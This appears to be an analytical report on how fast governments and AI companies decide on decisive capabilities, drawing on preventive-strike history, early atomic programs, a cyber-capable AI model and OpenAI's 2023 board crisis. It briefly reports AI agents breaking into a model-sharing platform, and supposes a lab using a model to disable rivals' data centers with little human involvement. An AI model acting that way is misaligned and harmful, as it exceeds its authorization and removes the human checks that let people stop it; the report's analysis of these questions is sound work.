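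For the next two weeks a small group discussed the plan. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that a long campaign would drain American weapons stocks and that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. He saw his job as presenting options and risks, so he did not say whether he thought the war was a good idea. Trump assumed that Iran would give in before it could close the strait. Vice President JD Vance was the only member of the inner circle who argued strongly against a full-scale war. The group left out the Treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to deal with any disruption of oil supplies, and the director of national intelligence.

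The CIA had been tracking Iran's leaders for months, according to an Associated Press timeline in Newsday (2026). The Washington Examiner's *How the Iran conflict was launched* (2026) reports that the Pentagon spent "the last couple of weeks" before the order to attack strengthening its forces in the region. American envoys held three rounds of talks with Iran, which also gave the military time to move. After intelligence arrived that Khamenei would meet other leaders above ground and in daylight, Netanyahu urged Trump to bring the attack forward.

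The last meeting began at about 5 p.m. on 26 February and lasted an hour and a half. Trump asked each person for a view. Vance called the war a bad idea but promised his support. The White House counsel said the plan was legally permissible, the only legal advice in the account. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the United States should not fight for regime change but could destroy Iran's missile program. Ratcliffe and Caine gave no opinion on whether to proceed, and the rest left the choice to Trump. "I think we need to do it," he said. Caine told him the order could wait until 4 p.m. the next day.

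Trump gave the order at 3:38 p.m. on 27 February, aboard Air Force One. At 12:25 he had told reporters that he had not made a final decision. The operation began at 1:15 a.m. Washington time, nine hours and 37 minutes after the order. During that time, crews loaded weapons and rehearsed once more.

Netanyahu's presentation came 16 days before the order, but several advisers said that Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before he chose a date. If they are right, the preparations and the talks account for most of the delay, and Khamenei's exposure ended the delay. The times are reliable because Caine gave them at a public briefing. The accounts of what people thought are less reliable, because the participants spoke privately about a disputed war and some had an interest in showing that they had foreseen the harm it did.

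The decision was also easier than one to strike for the first time, because Iran had responded only mildly to the American attack of June 2025, which encouraged Trump to expect another quick success. In the 2026 war, the targets included Iran's leaders, missiles and navy as well as its nuclear program, so the 16 days cover a broader decision than whether to bomb a laboratory.

### Strikes that never came

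Between 1945 and 1949, while only the United States had atomic bombs, some Americans proposed destroying the Soviet program before it could produce one. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would not let an unfriendly power make atomic weapons. The government never came close to ordering an attack. The American arsenal was small, with about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army might have responded by overrunning Western Europe. Many officials found it repugnant to start a war, and they saw no urgency. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. In April 1950 NSC 68, a major review of American strategy, considered and rejected preventive war.

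John F. Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb more seriously. In July 1963 he asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American military planners studied possible attacks, but a 1964 State Department analysis concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks, and that a raid might miss important sites. On 15 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, preferring to let a test take place. China tested its bomb 31 days later, sooner than American intelligence had thought likely.

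In the spring of 1994, North Korea began removing fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, from which it could extract plutonium for several bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the site, and William Perry, the defense secretary, believed that it would work. But he did not recommend the strike, because he expected North Korea to respond by attacking the South, in a war that planners thought would cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. On 16 June, Bill Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements and sanctions when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang with North Korea's offer to freeze its program. The two governments signed an agreement in October, which ended the immediate crisis.

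### What the cases have in common

Leaders usually considered these attacks for months or years before giving the final order. In every case where the date of that order is clear, the armed forces struck within about two days. Several orders came soon after something threatened or improved the chance to strike: a reactor about to start up, a journalist's question, or a meeting of Iran's leaders.

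Measured from when leaders seriously took up the choice, the times to the order or attack were roughly as follows: eight months for Osirak (from October 1980), six months for Syria (from March 2007), seven months for Israel's attack on Iran (from November 2024), and five days and 16 days for the two American attacks (from the final planning order and Netanyahu's presentation, respectively). The median is six months. Including the three strikes that never came and Bush's refusal in 2007 raises it to about eight months. Nine famous cases are limited evidence, and the intervals include deliberate waiting. Still, all three Israeli orders took longer than the seven weeks a leading AI model usually stays in first place. Only the two American attacks were faster, and both used existing forces and plans.

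These precedents fit a rival AI project only in part. A large data center, like a reactor, is fixed, expensive and visible from above. But Osirak was what the Arms Control Association calls a "solitary, soft target", while a developer can keep copies of a trained model in several places. In the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Ford, an American Air Force officer, expects later preventive strikes to be less effective because targets will be dispersed or hardened and intelligence will be limited. Leaders have more to argue about if they doubt that one strike will be enough. The strike on Osirak succeeded, but it also pushed Iraq into a secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb.

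A reactor also has a start-up date, and bombing it after that date risks spreading fallout, which gave ministers a reason to decide beforehand. A rival's AI project has no equally clear deadline, so leaders could keep waiting out of caution, as American officials did before 1949, or strike on weak evidence out of fear.

The purpose of an AI project would also be harder to prove. In 2007 American analysts were sure that Syria had built a reactor, but Bush refused to strike it because they couldn't show that it belonged to a weapons program. Satellite images of a data center would reveal even less, because the same chips can train a medical model or one designed to attack computer networks. Officials who wanted Bush's standard of proof would probably need information from inside the project, like the files Israel copied from the Syrian official.

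An AI capability might, however, remove one common cause of delay, the fear of starting a war, which Barak had about Syria and Perry had about Korea. If an attack on a rival's computers left no clear culprit, or also disabled the rival's means of retaliation, a leader would have less reason to hesitate. In 2007 Israel tried to reduce the risk of retaliation by choosing a small air raid and staying silent afterwards so that Syria's president could avoid a public humiliation, and Syria did not retaliate. But Israel's air force knew what its bombs would do to a building. The first user of a new AI capability would have much less experience to go on, and doubts about whether it would work might cancel out the time saved.

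## How long do governments take to recognize a decisive technology?

The leaders who ordered attacks on reactors already knew what an atomic bomb could do. Before 1945, governments first had to accept that such a bomb was possible. The American, British and Soviet governments each took more than a year to accept this after scientists or spies raised the possibility, but they moved much faster once they had a detailed plan or physical proof.

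### The first atomic programs

In late 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms can split. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling Franklin Roosevelt that this might lead to "extremely powerful bombs" and that he believed Germany was supporting such research. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), Roosevelt was preoccupied with events in Europe and did not meet Alexander Sachs, the economist carrying the letter, until 11 October, 70 days after Einstein signed it. Roosevelt was noncommittal that day and worried about funding, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning.

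Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It met within ten days and reported on 1 November. The government provided its first money, $6,000, in February 1940. This caution was reasonable given the evidence. Enrico Fermi, who was running the leading experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", and Einstein himself had suggested that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft.

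Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, supplied better evidence in a memorandum of March 1940. They calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, might be enough for a bomb. The figure was too low, but it made a bomb seem practical. Britain set up the MAUD Committee that spring to check the idea. The committee's draft report of July 1941 estimated that a bomb would need ten kilograms and take about two years to build. Winston Churchill approved a British project on 30 August, 17 months after the memorandum and about six weeks after the draft report.

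The draft also reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science. Two American reviews that year had disappointed him because neither promised a usable weapon soon. The British plan convinced him, and on 9 October 1941 he took it to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and at what cost, but not to start production. Bush sent a confirming American study on 27 November, and Roosevelt approved it on 19 January 1942. By then the country was at war and Bush had begun to organize the work. In March, Bush wrote that a bomb was possible in 1944, and Roosevelt answered within two days that time was "very much of the essence". He approved the full-scale project on 28 December 1942. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes that approval as inevitable because many smaller decisions had already committed the country.

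The length of the American lag depends heavily on the dates chosen. Roosevelt backed the research at the October meeting, 26 months after Einstein's letter, and final approval came almost 41 months after the letter. But the letter described only a possibility. The October meeting took place about 12 weeks after the MAUD draft, which made the first detailed case that a bomb would work.

The Soviet government learned of the British work from its agents in London in September 1941, at nearly the same time as Bush. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist in the Soviet air force, independently noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on uranium, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The government ordered uranium research to resume that September and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge early in 1943, but the project stayed small. On 20 August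 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee with first claim on the country's resources, led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD (the Soviet interior ministry).

That was 47 months after the first report from London. Disbelief explains only part of the delay. German troops were advancing on Moscow in the autumn of 1941, and a government that might not survive the winter had good reason to put off a weapon that would take years to develop. Hiroshima removed any doubt that the bomb worked, but the end of the war also freed the people and factories to build one.

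### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The United States recognized the first Soviet bomb much sooner. The Soviet Union tested it on 29 August 1949, and five days later an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust. Laboratories analyzed the dust and later samples, and on 19 September a panel led by Bush concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Harry Truman announced it on 23 September, 25 days after the test.

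Deciding how to respond took far longer. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American program, called for an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. At the end of the month the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program. The commissioners then split, and in November Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. They met Truman for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal explained his doubts, and Truman asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb. When his advisers said yes, he approved the work.

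The whole process took 155 days from the Soviet test. Recognition took at most 25 of them, and arguing about the response took the other 130. Even then Truman had approved only the development of a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. American scientists found a workable design in 1951 and tested it in November 1952.

| Government | Evidence | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Roosevelt backs bomb research, October 1941 | 26 months |
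| United States | MAUD draft, July 1941 | The same | 12 weeks |
| Britain | Frisch–Peierls memorandum, March 1940 | Churchill approves a project, August 1941 | 17 months |
| Soviet Union | Agents' report, September 1941 | All-out program, August 1945 | 47 months |
| Soviet Union | Hiroshima, August 1945 | The same | 14 days |
| United States | Soviet test, August 1949 | Truman announces it, September 1949 | 25 days |

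In the table, governments recognized a technology quickly after seeing a detailed plan or an actual explosion, and slowly after a theoretical argument or a secret report. A decisive AI capability that already works would be more like an explosion, because its makers could demonstrate it, and this favors an estimate of weeks for recognition. That estimate would be too low if the only way to demonstrate the capability were to carry out the attack, or if officials could not check that a test was realistic.

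### Causes of the delay

Experts gave the wartime leaders conflicting advice, partly because they were answering different questions. The first American review of 1941 covered ship engines, radioactive material to drop on an enemy, and bombs, but it discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons, which would have made a poor explosive. The MAUD Committee asked whether fast neutrons could set off uranium-235. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve the uranium project for the rest of the war. He changed his mind in September 1941 because someone had shown him a plan for a definite weapon, and he said that the United States had to build it first (remarks reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward*, 2014).

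Secrecy kept evidence from people who could have judged it. When Marcus Oliphant, a member of the MAUD Committee, visited the United States in August 1941, he found that Briggs had never shown his committee the British report, according to Y-12's *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence*. Frisch and Peierls were enemy aliens, so officials at first kept them off the committee their memorandum had prompted. Kurchatov could read the papers Soviet agents had stolen but could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. On 20 September 1949, the day after Bush's panel reached its verdict, the CIA again forecast the first Soviet bomb for mid-1953.

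Doubt also came from false alarms and the fear of deception. Beria suspected that the reports from London were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. The American detection system had raised 111 alerts before September 1949, all from natural causes, but its staff investigated the next one anyway because checking alerts was their job. A government can act on a conclusion that its leader does not fully accept. Truman announced the first Soviet test and ordered a hydrogen bomb in response, but in January 1953, days after leaving office, he told a reporter that he still doubted the Soviet Union had a working bomb.

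The 1949 alert moved quickly because the Air Force had been responsible for detecting foreign tests since 1947. In 1939 nobody was similarly responsible for deciding whether an atomic bomb was possible. Briggs already had a bureau to run, and his committee could advise but had little money of its own. Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who pressed hardest for faster work, went around Briggs to Bush, who had the authority Briggs lacked. In June 1940, as France was falling, Bush had gotten Roosevelt's approval for a national research committee in less than ten minutes.

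### Claude Mythos Preview

The US government learned of a dangerous AI capability in 2026 before the public did. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, it found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. News of the model leaked in late March, and Anthropic released it to a limited group of organizations on 7 April. An Anthropic official quoted in The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI* said the company had briefed senior American officials on the model's offensive and defensive uses before the release. In the week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of the main AI and security companies about what to do if AI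 came to favor attackers.

On the day of the release, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met bank executives about the risk. The recognition lag for senior officials was therefore close to zero or even negative. The exact date of Anthropic's first briefing is not public, so outsiders can't tell how long officials took to believe what they heard.

Using the model took longer. On 14 April, seven days after the release, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told departments that his office was preparing safeguards so that they could begin using Mythos. He did not promise access or give a date. The National Security Agency was already testing the model that month, according to Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026), a Hungarian report that relays Reuters. But on 10 June, 64 days after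 the release, agency technology leaders still said they had no clear direction from the White House, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. By 7 July, 91 days after the release, the government's cyber defense agency, CISA, was using Mythos to search government code for flaws, according to sources cited in Stanciuc (2026), *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*. CISA may have started earlier.

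A dispute between Anthropic and the government explains part of this delay. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain threat after they disagreed over limits on military use of its models, and in March Anthropic had won a court order against a ban on government use. Even if Barbaccia's department believed all the claims about Mythos, it could still face a legal and political problem in buying it.

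The government restricted the technology faster than it adopted it. After Anthropic released a public version with cyber safeguards in June, the White House abruptly demanded that the company bar foreign users, and Anthropic shut the model down worldwide. Selected organizations regained access to Mythos late that month, with government permission, and by 1 July the Commerce Department had agreed to lift its export controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). A few officials could impose a ban through one company, but every agency had to do its own work to put the model to use.

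Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of Mythos within a week of the release. China could read the public announcement the day it came out, but no public account seems to describe a private briefing for Beijing. For GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that followed in September, none of the three governments appears to have published when it first learned of the model's cyber capabilities. How long they took to recognize those capabilities is therefore unknown, and it can't be inferred from the broader measures that governments announced that autumn, because those measures responded to several concerns.

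### The new task force and the dialogue with China

Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, using his preferred name for AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) links the growing concern in Washington to a series of incidents that began in July, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If the force was a response to that breach, the government took nearly three months to announce it.

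The Super Intelligence Force could become the office responsible for recognizing a decisive AI capability. Under its charter, as described in Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, it must review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and propose improvements under existing law. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, so few steps separate its findings from a decision. But it has 120 days to report, more than twice the seven weeks for which a leading AI model typically stays in first place. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 16 October the force had started work and was telling laboratories to report incidents. If the companies comply, the government could recognize a decisive capability before the final report arrives in February 2027.

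Other parts of the government have made similar plans. The Justice Department set up a task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists contact with Clayton's group among the task force's duties. On 3 December the administration met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord at the end of September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the resulting deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, they will have hired their first auditors about three months after signing. At the same meeting, officials repeated their view that recent AI discoveries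 in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This is one of the few public statements of what the government believes about a specific capability, and outsiders can check it against later events.

The United States and China took a similar course. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks before a summit in September. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which set the next exchange for November. On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. On 11 November, 47 days after the White House announcement, Bessent still described the reporting channel as something the dialogue would create, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed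 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported only that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government appears to have said that the incident channel is working. If it is not, an official in Beijing who learned of a dangerous American model would have no more direct way to ask about it than in August, despite two summits and several announcements.

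### When a company knows first

Officials should find it easier to recognize a decisive capability when a company discovers it, because the company has test results and people who can explain them. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard needed Einstein's signature and Sachs's friendship with Roosevelt to get a hearing about the atomic bomb. Anthropic could brief senior officials directly, and those officials had a working model to test instead of a calculation. An agency that has watched a model break into the agency's own network also doesn't have to take the company's word for what the model can do. In June an American official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems.

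But the company decides when to tell the government. The government's recognition lag is therefore the time until the company tells officials what it has found, plus the time until they believe it. The wait to be told cannot have been long for Mythos, since Anthropic wanted to warn people who could fix the flaws. A company that planned to use a decisive capability itself would have a strong reason to stay silent, and officials might learn of it only when the company acted.

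Commercial interest can also lengthen the second part, because a company that warns its product is too dangerous to release is also advertising the product's power. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Officials who remember this may want to repeat a company's tests before acting, and they can do so quickly only if they already have their own testers and access to the model.

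The restrictions of June 2026 may make companies slower to report a decisive capability to the government. Anthropic had briefed the government early, and two months later the government forced it to withdraw a product worldwide. The public release prompted that order, not the briefing, but a company with an even more powerful model might reasonably fear that it would lose control of the model if it told officials. It might therefore finish its own deliberations before telling them.

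## What did OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis show about speed?

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, it had agreed to take him back. As far as anyone knows, no company has yet had a decisive AI capability, so there is no record of a board deciding whether to use one. The firing is a useful substitute because the directors of a leading AI company made a drastic decision in secret, and several of them later testified about it.

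They did so in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026, within two hours of starting to deliberate. The verdict does not settle whether the board handled the firing well, because Musk's claims were about a charitable trust and the money made from it.

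### The wait and the vote

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the six seats. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, held another. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent and had no shares in the company. Sutskever needed all three for a majority against Altman.

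Ilya Sutskever said in a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, partly reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one when several directors left in quick succession. He rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible until then. His trial testimony in May 2026 made him sound more active during the wait. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board.

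The independent directors' part is harder to date. After Sutskever told them his concerns, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever produced a 52-page memo, but he could not remember when he was asked for the screenshots. In October 2023, Toner published an article critical of OpenAI, and Sutskever at one point supported asking her to leave the board. He is unlikely to have been working with her against Altman at the same time, so the directors' joint deliberations probably lasted seven weeks at most.

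Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the independent directors. He feared a leak and thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In the memo, he suggested other people the board could question, but he did not check its stories with them and knew of no director who had. Toner testified at the trial that the board did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side or ask investors and customers for their views, according to Field and Lopatto (2026) in The Verge.

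According to GeekWire, which worked from court exhibits, the directors told Murati on Thursday evening that she would become interim chief executive, and told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday that he was out. They published the news immediately. All four directors had voted to remove him, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) referred to a "deliberative review process" and said it expected "a seamless transition". Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

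### The reversal

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. In its first public response, Microsoft backed her. But Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned by Friday night, and many other employees told them they would follow. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

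By 8:25 p.m. on Saturday, about 32 hours after the firing, Microsoft's lawyers had papers ready for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman's team. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to replace the shares they would give up. That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the merger and said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. Toner has disputed his account of the talks, though she testified that a merger was worth considering among the board's difficult options.

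On Sunday the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary of the crisis, Murati had spent her two days in the job trying to bring Altman back, and Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned, which gathered 738 signatures according to Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup*. Sutskever also signed a letter for Altman's return.

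The two sides agreed on Tuesday, 21 November that Altman would return and that the new board would consist of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. While Shear was talking to the directors, Altman had been texting Nadella about board candidates, and Nadella had objected to some of them. According to GeekWire's report of the trial, Nadella said the board was free to ignore him. Altman formally resumed his job on 29 November.

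Reviewing these events took far longer than the events themselves. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December, and the firm finished in March 2024 after dozens of interviews. In its summary, OpenAI said the old board had acted within its discretion but "on an abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry and without warning the people it depended on. OpenAI also said Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The company never published the full report, and the committee's two members, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. The judgment on Altman therefore deserves less weight than the criticism of the process, which Sutskever and Toner largely confirmed under oath.

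### Three different durations

Sutskever waited at least a year for a board majority to remove Altman. The board then went from telling Murati to firing Altman in less than a day, and the decision was reversed a little over four days later. Counting only the Thursday and Friday would leave out the year of waiting and make it seem that OpenAI's board could make a momentous decision overnight.

In the terms of the formula, most of the year was spent on authorization. Sutskever had already decided what he thought of Altman but did not have the votes. The wait ended because directors left, and there is no sign that he had persuaded any of them first. He needed a few weeks of discussion and some screenshots with the board of November 2023, but might have waited indefinitely with the board of a year earlier. A company's decision latency may therefore depend heavily on who happens to sit on its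 board when the question comes up.

The four days matter because a decision is not really complete if others can cancel it before it achieves its purpose. Altman lost his title at once, but the board wanted OpenAI to carry on under someone else, and that never happened.

### Why the board's authority failed

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, while effective authority is the ability to get other people to carry it out. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own kind, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. The directors never lost their formal authority. Altman confirmed in court that the old board fired him, rehired him and appointed its own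 successors.

The employees were the first group whose cooperation the directors had taken for granted. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". The board then gave them almost no reasons for firing Altman. Murati could have supplied some, since most of the memo's evidence had come from her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony, played at the trial, that Altman told different people opposite things, but during the crisis she worked for his return.

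Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on who ran the company. It did have an effective veto over some major decisions, including mergers, so the directors would probably have needed its consent to merge with Anthropic. But it could defeat the firing without using this veto or threatening to withdraw its computers, by making it easier for employees to leave. An employee who quits alone gives up unvested shares and has to find another job. Microsoft offered to cover the shares and keep the whole team together, with enough computing power to continue its work. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, quotes Toner as saying that this "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threats to leave much more credible. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, but his offer put the employees in a position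 to demand it themselves.

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a decision requires. The directors were the only formal veto players in Altman's removal, but the employees and Microsoft, whom the board had not consulted, were veto players in practice.

The directors could still have stood firm by letting the company collapse. The executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever disagreed and voted to bring Altman back, a choice he described at the trial as "a Hail Mary". A board might accept its company's collapse to stop it from doing something dangerous, but it needs a working company to carry out a difficult act.

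To prepare better, the directors would have had to sound out Microsoft and hundreds of employees. They could hardly have done so without Altman hearing of it, and Sutskever thought that would end the effort. Secrecy therefore made the vote fast but left the result easy to reverse. The planners of the 1945 atomic bombings kept their secret better because a bomber squadron could train for months without most of its members knowing what they would drop. A company could rehearse its engineers in the same way only if the work did not reveal its purpose.

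### Would a decisive AI act go the same way?

Suppose OpenAI's directors voted one night to have a model disable every rival's data centers. If the attack needed several weeks of work by hundreds of engineers, on computers rented from another company, each team would still have to decide whether to do its part, and the cloud company's executives and lawyers would have to decide whether to allow it. Any of them could refuse or tell the government. In 2023 employees and an investor defeated the board in four days, so they would have ample time to stop an attack that took weeks. An estimate of how long such an act would take to authorize should include the time needed to get consent from everyone who could stop it by refusing.

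The estimate changes if a few people could launch the attack within an hour from machines the company already controls. Unlike Altman's firing, the attack could not be reversed once it had wrecked its targets, and a staff revolt that took days to organize would come too late to stop it. Effective authority therefore slows an act more when the act needs more people and takes longer to carry out. It might add almost no delay to an act that an AI system could perform largely by itself.

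OpenAI's employees were also defending their chief executive in 2023, so the crisis is poor evidence that they would resist an order from him. A chief executive who wanted to act might not wait for the board. According to GeekWire, Toner and McCauley learned from social media that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman has said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he probably sent no email about the release. Releasing a chatbot is a much smaller matter than attacking a rival, but the episode shows that directors can't delay a decision if they don't know about it.

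One objection to using this case is that a personnel dispute differs from a shared emergency. WilmerHale found that the firing had nothing to do with product safety, and employees saw a popular leader removed for reasons nobody explained. If tests had shown that a rival was about to build something catastrophic, employees and investors would have faced a common danger. Microsoft's 32 hours show how fast a very large company can work when its leaders agree on a goal, although drawing up papers is easier than attacking a competitor. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, argues that even the 2023 removal would have held if the directors had given their reasons from the start and handled the rest of it well. On that view, the board lost because of mistakes that a few hours of explanation could have prevented.

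The objection is strong for responses that most people would accept, such as securing the company's own models or warning the government, but weaker for an attack. Engineers who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether to break into other companies' computers, especially if they might go to prison. An investor as exposed as Microsoft would want its own lawyers to review the plan. An emergency would give all these people a reason to hurry, but it would also make a mistake more harmful.

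OpenAI's governance has also changed. The new board created a whistleblower hotline and more committees. In 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, still under the nonprofit's control. It can now offer its products through any cloud provider, which makes it less dependent on Microsoft. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that by May 2026 the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman, and that all but one also sat on the board of the business. A board this close to management is less likely to surprise the company, so its decisions should meet less resistance than those of 2023. OpenAI would therefore act sooner on a decision Altman supported, and the board would be less likely to stop him, though employees could still refuse to do the work.

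## How fast do AI companies decide on dangerous capabilities now?

AI companies had to decide what to do about dangerous models several times in 2026, and many of those decisions have public dates. Once a company recognized a problem, it usually stopped work within a day. Releasing a model or resuming training took much longer, often several weeks. Outsiders learned of important events between one day and almost three months after they happened.

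### Who has to approve

OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are under its *Preparedness Framework*. It may not release a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A system able to disable every rival's data centers would almost certainly meet this standard, but a model can also meet it while being far short of decisive.

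The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, recommends the level and type of safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees management's decisions. OpenAI made this committee an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). According to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the committee can delay a release until the company resolves the safety concerns. A release therefore needs management's approval and goes ahead unless the committee delays it.

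Since the summer of 2026 OpenAI has added checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The advisory group and the board committee "may" take part in these decisions but don't have to, so outsiders can't tell how many bodies must agree in a given case.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which also ties safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic also has an unusual outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and can elect a majority of the directors. Replacing directors is a slow way to influence a decision that takes a few days, so the trust would influence it mostly through directors it had already chosen. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework with its own capability thresholds. It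 belongs to a much larger company, Alphabet, and a decision as grave as using a decisive capability would probably go up to Alphabet's executives.

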